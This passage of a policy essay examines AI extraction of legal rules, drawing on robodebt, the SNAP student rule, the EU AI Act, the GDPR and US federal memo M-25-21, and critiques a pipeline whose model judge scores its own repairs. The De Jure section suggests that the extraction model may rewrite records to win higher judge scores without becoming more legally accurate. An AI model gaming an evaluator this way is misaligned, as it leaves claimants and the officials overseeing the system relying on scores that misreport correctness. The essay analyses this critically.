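0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (600 − 254) = 75 + 207.60 = A$282.60.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to a calculated debt of A$3,673.80, which a 10 percent recovery fee could raise to A$4,041.18, even though the person owes nothing.

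Averaging can also work in a person's favour. Someone who earned A$208 every second fortnight and nothing in between should have lost A$52 of benefit in each fortnight with earnings (leaving aside the credits that some recipients could build up). Their average is A$104, the most a person could earn in a fortnight without losing any benefit, so under averaging they would lose nothing. Whether it helps or harms the recipient, averaging usually gives the wrong result because steady incomes were rare. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that an analysis for the later Royal Commission found that only about 5 percent of Newstart recipients with income had a stable income over the financial year.

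The example resembles a real case in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017). Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there until the following June. She received a demand for A$5,874.53. When she asked for a reassessment, a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

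In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaged tax data. The court declared such a debt decision invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the average was the government's only evidence that the person had earned more than they reported.

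A programmer who compared the software with its specification could have found that it divided, compared and subtracted as intended. The Ombudsman's investigation didn't catch the problem either. Glenn examined the business rules behind the system and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. He warned that missing information could distort the amounts and criticised the department for not modelling how often this happened. But a calculation can be accurate in this sense and still use a method that the law doesn't allow. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, by contrast, rejected income averaging as a basis for debts in numerous decisions, but the government continued the scheme, as another Federal Court judge, Beach, noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Staff had applied the same method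 by hand to 100,000 cases before the automated version began, so the fault did not come from translating it into code.

Robodebt is an imperfect example of an interpretive choice, because averaging income was never one of several equally good readings of the Act. Officials had raised doubts about the method's legality before the scheme began, although Witt and colleagues describe it as a case of legal errors that people encoded inadvertently. The case still shows how much money can depend on a single rule about how to count income. It also shows that a reviewer has to compare the rule with the law itself, since the specification may be wrong.

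### Who may choose

Courts have the final say on what a statute means, but agencies have to act long before a court rules on most provisions. Within the limits the legislature has set, they may adopt and apply a reading until a court corrects them. Diver objects to leaving this choice to whoever writes the code, because the coders would then decide both how to read a rule and what ways out to provide when the result is wrong. On this view, the process needs a person with the authority to choose, not just any person.

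The SNAP provision on averaging students' working hours is an example of such authority. The arithmetic is much the same as in robodebt, but the federal regulation explicitly grants the power to average, limits it and requires the agency to record its choice.

A company that encodes a legal rule, such as a bank's reporting duty, can't decide for others what the rule means. But it still has to choose an interpretation to act on, and it bears the consequences if the regulator disagrees, so someone with the authority to commit the company should make that choice.

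Holding someone accountable for a choice also requires knowing who made it. In 2023 the Royal Commission on robodebt referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which has since reported on its investigation of their conduct. Evidence from the Royal Commission also helped to reopen the court case, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. The settlement came more than six years after the scheme ended, a long wait for people who had paid debts they didn't owe. But it was possible because investigators could trace who had proposed, questioned and approved the method. If a model had picked the method and nobody had noticed that there was a choice, investigators would have had much less to trace.

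### Objections to the argument

Many legal provisions require no interpretive choice. The American legal scholar Harry Surden argues that provisions vary in how determinate they are, and that some are certain enough for computers to apply. For example, section 12 of the Copyright Act defines "a Parliament" as the national parliament, a state parliament or a territory legislature, and Witt and colleagues describe its interpretation as fairly straightforward. Mohun and Roberts likewise hold that prescriptive rules leave little ambiguity.

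Burdon and colleagues reply that a plain reading is only one method of interpretation, and that modern courts also consider context and purpose. They are right, but the results may not often differ. A 16-year-old student is "17 or younger" under any method. For rules like this, the argument that interpretation needs a person with legal authority doesn't apply, and the case for human review depends on how often machines get the rules wrong.

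It is harder to know in advance which rules these are. Perron and Logie's "navigable water" had looked simple too. A provision can also be clear in most cases and open to interpretation in a few. "Enrolled at least half-time" is clear once a school has defined half-time, but less clear for a student who splits courses between two schools.

Governments already let outsiders interpret the law, too. Programmers chose readings for Colorado's benefits system, and few ministers could explain the code their departments run. If this is acceptable, why shouldn't a model do the same work? One answer is that the agency remains responsible for what its contractors produce, just as the people who sued over robodebt sued the Commonwealth. The practice does justify the word "adopt" in the argument's conclusion, because an official need not draft a reading personally, as long as the official knows what it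 is and approves it. Colorado's 900 incorrect rules suggest the risk of skipping that step.

A model may also read a statute better than a junior official does. This is quite plausible with the models of late 2026, at least when the provision's context fits into the prompt. But reading a statute well doesn't give the model legal authority, just as a law professor who understands the SNAP student rule better than the state official who administers it still can't set the state's policy. The objection has more force against careless review, because an official who overrules a better reading makes things worse. An agency could reduce this risk by showing officials the model's reasons and asking them to write down their own when they disagree. A legislature could also give automated systems more authority than they have now, so the third step of the argument describes current law and might not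 always hold.

The most serious practical objection is that adoption can become a formality, and robodebt supports it. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an Australian legal magazine's account of the Royal Commission's findings, reports that one department repeatedly told another in early 2015 that the plan raised a need for legislative change. The social services minister signed a minute that mentioned this possibility. Cabinet had the authority to approve the plan, but the proposal it approved did not disclose the scheme's central rule, which was to use income averaging to determine what people were entitled to.

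The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) sought to make such approvals more meaningful by recommending that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Rule records need similar safeguards. Signing a batch of 3,000 records gives them authority in form only, so an official who adopts a reading should see the source passage, the main alternative reading, an example of someone whose result would differ, and any legal advice.

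### Deciding, leaving open and not encoding

Some choices need a decision before anyone runs the code because everyone should get the same answer and the agency has the power to give it. One example is the period over which to average a student's hours. Witt and colleagues set out a procedure that follows the approach of Australian courts. The interpreter reads the provision, then reads it in the context of the whole Act, and then considers its purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter turns to general presumptions, such as the presumption that laws don't apply retrospectively. The team then returns to the text, encodes it and tests the code against decided cases. For section 12, text, context and purpose are enough. If no available reading produces the result the agency wants, the agency has to ask the legislature to change the law.

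Other choices should be left to a caseworker, such as whether a student parent has "adequate" child care. A fixed definition, such as a licensed place within ten miles, would be easy to program, but it would wrongly count child care as adequate for a parent who works nights when the nearest centre is closed. The record can instead hold the condition as a question for the caseworker.

In the copyright experiment, coders marked such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them, though Witt and colleagues acknowledge that a more robust solution is desirable. Because a note doesn't stop a program from running, software that reaches an open condition should wait for a person's answer and record who gave it.

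When caseworkers have discretion, two of them may treat similar parents differently, and written guidance only partly prevents this. Removing discretion can be worse. Diver cites research by the Child Poverty Action Group on Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's digital benefit, which found that the interpretation of the law built into the system differed from the legislation. The design also left staff little room to work around the problems this caused, for example by letting someone claim earlier than usual where fairness justified it.

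A few provisions, such as fair dealing, are better left out of executable code because they depend almost entirely on weighing one consideration against another. Software can show a person the five statutory matters, but a program that scores each one and adds up the points replaces the legal test with a different one. Witt and colleagues consider prescriptive, transactional and self-contained rules the most suitable for encoding. Diver warns that governments looking for savings may extend encoding beyond such rules to areas once thought unsuitable.

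A model can suggest which of these treatments a provision needs, but someone with authority should confirm the suggestion, because treating an open term as settled takes a decision away from the caseworker. The agency should also record each provision it leaves out, with the source passage and the office that decides. Without this record, the software will run as though the provision did not exist, and a later reviewer won't be able to tell whether the agency left it out on purpose or by mistake.

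## What the law requires of those who use extracted rules

Some laws already require a person to oversee automated decisions about benefits. But their drafters mostly had in mind systems that assess individual people, and the laws don't fit rule extraction well.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a food programme with the same student rule as SNAP. A language model drafts the eligibility rules, an official approves them, and software that doesn't use a language model applies them to claimants. The draft omits the exemption for students who care for a child aged 6 to 11 and have no adequate child care, and the official doesn't notice. When a student with an eight-year-old and no child care applies, the software wrongly refuses her.

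### Is the software an AI system?

The European Union's AI Act places some of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system is high-risk even if it only evaluates eligibility and someone else grants the benefit. An official's approval doesn't change that classification, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

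The software is therefore high-risk if it counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The agency could probably rely on this exclusion if officials had written the student rule by hand, but a model wrote the draft, so the exclusion may not apply.

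The word "solely" suggests that the exclusion no longer applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also suggest this, because they count building a system as part of its lifecycle and describe basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. Recital 12 also mentions the capability to derive algorithms from inputs, which nearly describes a model that turns a regulation into code.

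The argument on the other side is that the finished program infers nothing. It only carries out fixed instructions, and the model that drafted them is a separate tool. If a model's help with the writing were enough, almost any program written with a coding assistant would become an AI system, which is implausible because the definition is meant to exclude simple software. The official who approved the rules also arguably defined them, much as a minister makes a regulation that someone else drafted.

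This second reading seems better where an official checked the rules and adopted them. It is weak where the official approved thousands of records without reading them, because then no person defined the rules in any ordinary sense. An agency that reviews carefully would have a stronger argument that the Act does not apply to it, and the Act's oversight duties would apply to the agencies that most need them.

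Whether software counts as AI under the EU's AI Act may depend as much on its type as on who drafted the rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count expert systems as AI when they draw conclusions from rules that human experts encoded. The Imperial College nationality program looks like such a system, although people wrote every rule in it. The same rules written as plain if–then statements would give a claimant the same answer, but they look more like basic data processing, which the guidelines exclude. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises the guidelines for magnifying the contradictions in the Act's recital. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, so an agency would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

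### Is drafting the rules only preparation?

The drafting model is certainly an AI system, but it doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so that providers can't escape the rules by splitting a system up. This clearly covers the drafting model if the software that applies its rules is also AI. If that software isn't AI, the agency could argue that neither part is high-risk, since the model doesn't evaluate anyone, and that the rules for high-risk systems therefore don't cover the student's refusal.

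Even a system on the high-risk list can qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3), for example if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or a task preparatory to an assessment. One of the Act's own examples of a procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is almost a definition of rule extraction. But the European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and holds that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. Its examples from public benefits show where it would draw the line:

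| What the AI does | What the case handler still does | Draft classification |
|---|---|---|
| Points to relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Works out how they apply to the case | Exempt |
| Supplies facts, such as the applicant's age | Reviews the facts and evaluates eligibility | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports | Reviews the relevant information in the reports | Exempt |
| Answers legal questions about a particular application | Decides on the basis of those answers | High-risk |

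An extracted rule is general, like a list of relevant provisions, but it influences the result at least as much as the legal answers do. In the exempt examples, a person still has to assess the case after the AI has finished, whereas in the student's case the software acts on the rule directly and nobody assesses the case. The exemption should therefore not apply, though it would cover a tool that only finds the relevant passages and leaves officials to write the rules.

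Many other uses of extraction are outside the high-risk list. A bank that extracts its own reporting duties, for example, isn't deciding anyone's benefits. The European Commission gives the similar example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system doesn't count as a law enforcement system. Most companies that extract rules for compliance will have no duty of human oversight under the Act, even if a wrong rule could cause them large losses.

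### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

If the agency's system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also be supplied to users in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2), as *EU AI Act human oversight* summarises it, makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

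Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, because an official could complete a course on it and still approve the student rule without opening the regulation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards are lacking for judging when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias, and that testing compliance will be complex.

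Article 14 also focuses on oversight while the software is in use, when a missing exemption is hard to notice because the decisions look consistent. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this for benefits, although double encoding would apply much the same idea to rules.

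None of this binds the agency yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use by those dates into line, unless they significantly change the design before then, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

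### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 covers ordinary software as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The decision to refuse the student's application fits this description, because software made it from her personal data and nobody looked at her case. The official's approval of the rule doesn't change this, because it came before she applied and wasn't a decision about her.

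There are exceptions, and a benefits agency would probably rely on the one for decisions that a national or EU law authorises. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards for the people affected. The agency would need to show that it has those safeguards, which is different from showing that someone reviewed the rules.

An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker confirm each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to meet their payments and passed the scores to lenders. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, dividing the work between two organisations would have removed the person's protection.

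By the same reasoning, a caseworker who confirms whatever the screen shows doesn't turn the refusal into a human decision. The judgment probably doesn't cover the drafting model, because a credit score concerns one identified person, while a draft rule concerns everyone and the model needs no personal data to write it. But the Court's approach of asking what really determined the outcome would also make sense for the AI Act. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher cited in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations draw on the GDPR when deciding how to oversee AI.

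### Federal agencies in the United States

The main American requirements are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies' management. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. It presumes that AI used as a principal basis for deciding claims to critical federal benefits is high-impact. AI can be high-impact even with human oversight.

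The student's case raises the same difficulty here as in Europe. The memo's definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and its requirements cover only the functions of a system that implement AI or rely on it. The agency could say that it based the refusal on the approved rules, not the model's draft, but that would be hard to maintain if the official had approved the draft unchanged. An agency that rejects the presumption must also give its chief AI officer written reasons and publish a summary.

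If the memo applies, the agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment. Someone inside the agency who took no part in the development must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. Much of this work comes before deployment, so the memo suits rule extraction better than Article 14 does. Testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a single test case with an eight-year-old child and no available child care would have exposed the missing exemption.

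The memo has large gaps, however. It binds federal agencies, but state agencies decide SNAP applications, so it normally wouldn't cover a state that extracts its own rules. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and a chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so the student couldn't sue an agency for ignoring it.

Compliance has also been patchy. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the agency select its work. ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the other three had assessments made under guidance older than the memo. Four had no documentation of data-quality testing. Staff said they had checked the data, but FedScoop's *Data documentation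 for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had not made documenting or standardising the checks a priority.

These systems didn't extract rules, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that the checks were poor. But without a record, nobody outside the team can tell whether a check was careful, and the same is true of an official's approval of a rule. The deadline for the safeguards passed in April 2026. The memo requires agencies to safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but the IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November as its remedy.

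### The duty to give reasons

When a federal agency makes or repeals a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

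Encoding an existing rule doesn't normally count as making a new one. But if the software drops an exemption, it changes who can get a benefit without public notice or comment, as Citron argued about Colorado's benefits system. An agency's duty to give reasons applies more directly when it uses extracted rules to choose regulations for repeal, as with the deregulation tool shown to the US housing department. If the agency's reason for repealing a regulation is that the model listed it as unnecessary, a court is unlikely to accept that reason.

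Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. Its examples concern public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says people generally can't tell how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, also reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to defend.

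The warning applies less to extracting rules than to sorting comments. A court needs the agency's reasons, and an official who has read the regulation and the statute behind it can give them without knowing how the model works. A rule record that includes its source passage makes this fairly easy. It is much harder to reconstruct why a model counted 40,000 comments as hostile. An agency is most at risk when it relies on what the model did not find, such as when it repeals a rule because the model found no statute that requires the rule. No source passage can support that conclusion, so someone has to search the statutes.

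### Who answers for a wrong rule

The student will complain to the agency, since she has no contract with the vendor and has probably never heard of the reviewer. The AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, often the vendor, and its deployer, here the agency. But an agency that adapts a general-purpose model to decide benefits may become a provider itself, because it has changed the system's intended purpose, as the European Commission warns. A vendor can't avoid responsibility just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability for agencies' own AI and their vendors' AI.

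The fairest arrangement is for the agency to be fully liable to the student and then recover its costs from the vendor where the contract allows it. A vendor that advertised complete coverage but skipped part of the regulation should pay for the resulting error. If the agency supplied an outdated text, it should bear the cost itself.

The reviewer's position is more difficult. An official who has one 40-hour week to approve 3,000 records has 48 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read the source passages. If something goes wrong, the record carries the official's signature but not the names of the manager who set the deadline or the vendor who built the tool, so human review protects them but not the official or the claimant. The researcher Ben Green addresses this kind of problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *The EU AI Act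 looks to implement human oversight* takes up his proposal to move from human to institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review and approval.

The student can appeal against the agency without knowing any official's name, and a tribunal can correct her case. An appeal therefore does not strictly need, as is usually argued, a named person who can explain why the rule reads as it does and change it. But correcting her case leaves the rule in place for the next parent, just as the tribunal decisions against robodebt left income averaging in place. For an appeal to help anyone besides the person who brings it, an official must receive the result and have the power to suspend the rule.

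Green's proposal is therefore compatible with naming a reviewer. The agency should justify the system and set a workload that allows real checking, and the reviewer should be able to reject a record or refuse to sign a batch. A reviewer with those powers can fairly be held responsible for a careless check, such as approving the student rule without counting its exemptions. If the reviewer lacks them, whoever set the terms of the review is responsible.

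## Whether automatic checks can replace human review

An official with 48 seconds for each record has no time to compare it with the regulation. Software can make that comparison for every record and repeat it whenever the regulation changes. If automatic checks caught errors at least as well as people, an agency could reasonably replace human review with them.

*De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that automatic checks can replace human review. The team, from the investment company Vanguard, built a pipeline that extracts rules from regulations, scores them with a model judge and repairs the weak ones, all without human help.

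### How De Jure works

De Jure splits a document into its sections and gives each one to a language model. The model records the section's details (title, citation and dates), its definitions and its rules. Each rule record includes conditions, exceptions and an exact quotation from the source.

A separate model, Cohere's Compass, then scores this output from 0 to 5 on 19 criteria and writes a reason for each score. It applies six criteria to the section's details, then five to the definitions, then eight to each rule. This order lets the pipeline repair a wrong definition before Compass scores the rules that depend on it. If the average score at any stage is below 90 percent, the extraction model receives the scores and criticisms and tries again, up to three times. The pipeline keeps the version with the highest score.

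Guliani and colleagues tested De Jure on the US Investment Advisers Act, HIPAA and the EU AI Act. The table gives the judge's average scores for GPT-5-mini and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

| What the judge scored | Advisers Act, GPT-5-mini | Advisers Act, Qwen3-VL-8B | HIPAA, GPT-5-mini | HIPAA, Qwen3-VL-8B | AI Act, GPT-5-mini | AI Act, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section details | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.65 |
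| Definitions | 4.83 | 4.87 | 4.61 | 4.71 | 4.69 | 4.82 |
| Rules | 4.75 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.65 |
| Overall | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.71 |

Guliani and colleagues also compared De Jure with Policy→Tests. One model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, and another answered each question twice, once using De Jure's rules and once using Policy→Tests' rules. A model acting as judge rated the De Jure answers better 73.75 percent of the time when the answering model was given one rule per question, 77.42 percent with five rules and 84 percent with ten. The researchers conclude that explicit criteria "can substitute for human annotation in highly complex regulatory domains".

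### The case for replacement

In De Jure, "annotation" means writing gold sets and labels, which is narrower than human review before use. But De Jure has no step at which a person approves a record, so anyone who uses its output directly relies on its judge instead of a human reviewer.

There are good reasons to replace human review with automatic checks. Writing rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. A model judge applies the same criteria to the last record as to the first, and gives a written reason for every score, which few human reviewers do.

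People aren't a perfect standard either, so an automated judge could make mistakes and still do better than they do. The three Australian coders disagreed about the Copyright Act, and Colorado's programmers got hundreds of rules wrong. In a memo to state agencies, FNS warned that confusion about what counts as higher education under the SNAP student rule may have led states to restrict people unnecessarily.

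In *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026) describe another system that still needed human review. It uses several models together to turn regulations into tests for companies' software. They report expert-level performance on financial rules, with an average F1 of 91.7 percent, and a fall in the time for writing and reviewing tests from at least 5.7 hours to 2.5. However, the experts in the comparison were three senior testing engineers, not lawyers. The team relied on expert feedback to decide which formal requirements were right, and left those the system could not resolve for experts to review.

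Datla and colleagues disagree with Guliani's team and call human oversight "essential" in high-stakes rule extraction. But they cite as support the Georgetown report, which tested GPT-4o and chatbots from 2024, and they did not have people independently check their own model judge's verdicts. Neither team has compared a judge with a human reviewer, so their disagreement remains open.

Replacing human reviewers with an automatic judge like De Jure's makes sense if its scores reflect legal correctness, its criteria cover what matters, and rules that score high are safe to use.

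### Do the scores track legal correctness?

Guliani and colleagues report no scores from lawyers. Models extracted the rules, scored them, wrote the questions, answered them and chose the better answers. They cite earlier research in which model judges agreed more closely with people when scoring separate criteria, but that research covered chatbot answers and other generated text, not law.

Lawyers could calibrate the judge by scoring a sample of the same records without seeing its scores. A high rate of agreement could still mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the judge passes all 950 correct records and 40 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the lawyers on 96 percent of the records but misses 80 percent of the errors. An agency needs to know how many of the passed records are wrong.

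The win rates over Policy→Tests don't fill this gap. They show which of two answers a model preferred, and both answers could be wrong. De Jure's records quote the regulation, while the Policy→Tests format only cites it, so the answering model could read the original wording even where De Jure had filled in another field badly. The comparison used only sections that Policy→Tests had covered, which makes it fairer but means it provides no evidence about omitted sections.

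De Jure's selection method probably also inflates its scores, because the same judge picks the best version of a record and supplies the reported score. Suppose a pipeline produces three equally good versions of a record, and the judge's score for each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the three scores will on average be about 0.25 points too high. The effect in De Jure is smaller where a record passes at the first attempt.

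Luck in scoring can't explain all of the gains from retries. In a test on HIPAA with an older small model, Llama-3.1-8B, allowing one retry raised the overall score by only 0.01 points, but allowing a second raised it by another 0.47, almost entirely through better scores for definitions. But the new versions may suit the judge better without being closer to the law, because the repair prompt gives the model the judge's criticisms and tells it to "achieve the highest score on all mentioned criteria". Having a different judge score the final versions would help to show whether they are closer to the law or only suit the first judge better.

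Guliani and colleagues argue that their judge is not lenient, because a lenient judge would have given all three texts much the same score. They ranked the texts by difficulty based on their structure, and the scores followed the same order, from about 4.84 for the Advisers Act to 4.76 for HIPAA and 4.71 for the AI Act.

The breakdown in the table weakens this reply. Most of the drop in scores from the easiest to the hardest text comes from section details, such as titles and dates. The scores for the rules themselves hardly change. They are 4.75, 4.75 and 4.71 with GPT-5-mini and 4.64, 4.66 and 4.65 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Either the rules in the AI Act are about as easy to extract as those in the Advisers Act, which the team's ranking makes unlikely, or the judge is not very sensitive to the difference.

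They also point to a record that the judge failed. It came from a HIPAA provision that lets hospitals, insurers and their contractors choose their own security measures but requires them to consider certain factors. The judge gave the first version 55 percent, marking it down for its short summary and its rule type. After one repair, the record scored exactly 90 percent and passed. This does show that the judge can reject a record and give specific reasons.

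But the repaired record is still wrong. eCFR's *§ 164.306 Security standards* lists four factors: the organisation's size and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, the cost of the measures, and the probability and criticality of risks to health information. The record has only the first three, yet the judge gave it 5 out of 5 for completeness. The source text shown in the example also stops after the third factor, so the judge could not have caught the omission if it worked from that text. If it had the full text, it missed the omission. A hospital that relied on the record would consider what a security measure costs but not how likely or how serious a breach would be.

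The repair also changed the rule type from "clarification" to "definition-application", as specified in the judge's feedback. That label is hard to defend because the provision doesn't define anything. It permits organisations to choose their measures and requires them to consider the factors.

Using separate models for extraction and judging, as De Jure does, reduces the risk that a model approves its own mistakes. It doesn't help when both models receive the same incomplete text. Different models also learn from many of the same public documents, including some that contain misreadings of the law, so the judge may share the extractor's error even when the text is complete.

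### What the criteria leave out

De Jure's judge scores rules one at a time, and none of its 19 criteria covers whether the extraction model found every rule in the section. If the model missed the state agency's duty to specify in its state plan that it averages students' working hours, the judge could still give full marks to every other record of the student rule. If the model finds no rules in a section, the pipeline moves on without running the judge.

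The judge's instructions also class some serious faults as minor. Under the completeness criterion, missing conditions are "minor issues", but a record of the student rule that omits "at least half-time" would bar someone who takes one evening class a week from SNAP. A careful judge might still catch this under another criterion, which includes noting omitted critical qualifiers. But under that criterion, exceptions need only capture the "primary requirements", and a judge could decide that a record with ten of the eleven student exemptions does so.

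Averaging can also hide problems the judge does notice. A rule needs 36 of 40 points across eight criteria to pass, so it could score 1 out of 5 for completeness, which the instructions describe as "major problems", and still pass with full marks on everything else. In practice, a judge that found a major omission would probably lower other scores too, as it did in the HIPAA example. Still, completeness was the lowest of the eight scores for every model on the Advisers Act, between 4.06 and 4.27. The averages also include criteria on which nearly every record gets 5, such as neutrality and the absence of invented content, and the judge gives 5 whenever a criterion doesn't apply.

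Guliani and colleagues tried a stricter version that repairs a record if any single score is below 4. The average score was the same, 4.66, so they kept the cheaper version. An agency should probably choose the stricter one, because an error in a single record can make a student lose an exemption even when the average is high.

For the same reason, a high score doesn't make a rule safe to use. An average of 4.75 could come from slight flaws in every record or from a few badly wrong records among many perfect ones. The harm depends on which rules are wrong and what the software does with them, and the judge receives no information about either.

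### What other checks can establish

Other automatic checks are usually cheaper and more predictable than model judges. Each establishes something definite but misses some errors in the student rule.

**Format checks.** Schema validation checks that a record has the required fields and that each contains the right kind of value. It can still pass a record with the wrong number. The SNAP student exemption for paid work requires 20 hours a week, while the work rules shortly after it in the eCFR penalise people who quit a job of 30 or more hours a week without good cause. If a model copied the 30 into the student exemption, the record would pass because 30 is a plausible number of hours.

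Stricter checks of form have the same limit. Xue and colleagues cite a New York Stock Exchange rule that defines a block as at least 10,000 shares or a quantity of stock worth at least $200,000. Their formal version tests whether the "price" is at least $200,000, and it satisfies all their constraints. But if the software treats this as the price of one share, it won't classify 5,000 shares at $50 as a block, although they are worth $250,000.

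A contradiction solver can prove that a set of rules contains no conflict, which no human reader could do reliably for thousands of records. But it misses mistakes that don't create a conflict. For example, a model might join the eleven student exemptions with "and" instead of "or", a kind of mistake that Horner and colleagues saw in their experiments. A student would then have to be a single parent, receive cash benefits, be unfit, work 20 hours a week and meet the other seven conditions. Hardly anyone could qualify, but the solver would accept the rules.

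A **unit test** runs the program on an imagined person and compares the result with the expected one, so its value depends on where the expected result came from. Xue and colleagues generate tests from the extracted requirements, with values on both sides of each threshold. If a record wrongly required 30 hours of work, this method would produce test students who work 29 and 30 hours, and a program built from the same record would pass.

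A person who wrote the tests from the regulation would catch that error by including a student who works 25 hours. But suppose the state averages working hours over a month and the program checks each week separately. If every student in the tests works the same number of hours each week, the program passes, but it would wrongly refuse a real student who works 10 hours one week and 30 the next, for an average of 20.

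**Agreement between models.** Xue and colleagues had GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 separately list the main concepts in a set of regulations and kept those that at least two models listed. This removes many concepts that only one model made up. If each model independently makes a particular mistake 10 percent of the time, at least two of the three will make it only 2.8 percent of the time. Voting can also discard something correct that only one model found, so in later steps, where omissions were the greater danger, the team combined everything the models proposed.

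The calculation fails when the mistakes have a common cause. If the wording of a provision misleads all three models 5 percent of the time, voting can't bring the error rate below 5 percent, however accurate each model is otherwise. The student exemption for people who are "physically or mentally unfit" could be such a case. The work-registration rules exempt people who are "unfit for employment", and readers may naturally assume that the two phrases mean the same thing. The page on *7 CFR § 273.5(b)* in Connecticut's policy manual applies the work-registration definition to students.

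However, FNS explained in December 2024 that the student exemption is distinct. It concerns the ability to work while studying at least half-time, so it can cover more people, such as some students who get help from their college's disability office. States have discretion here, so Connecticut may have chosen the narrower definition deliberately. But three models could all produce it just because the phrases look alike, and their agreement would make the reading seem more reliable than it is.

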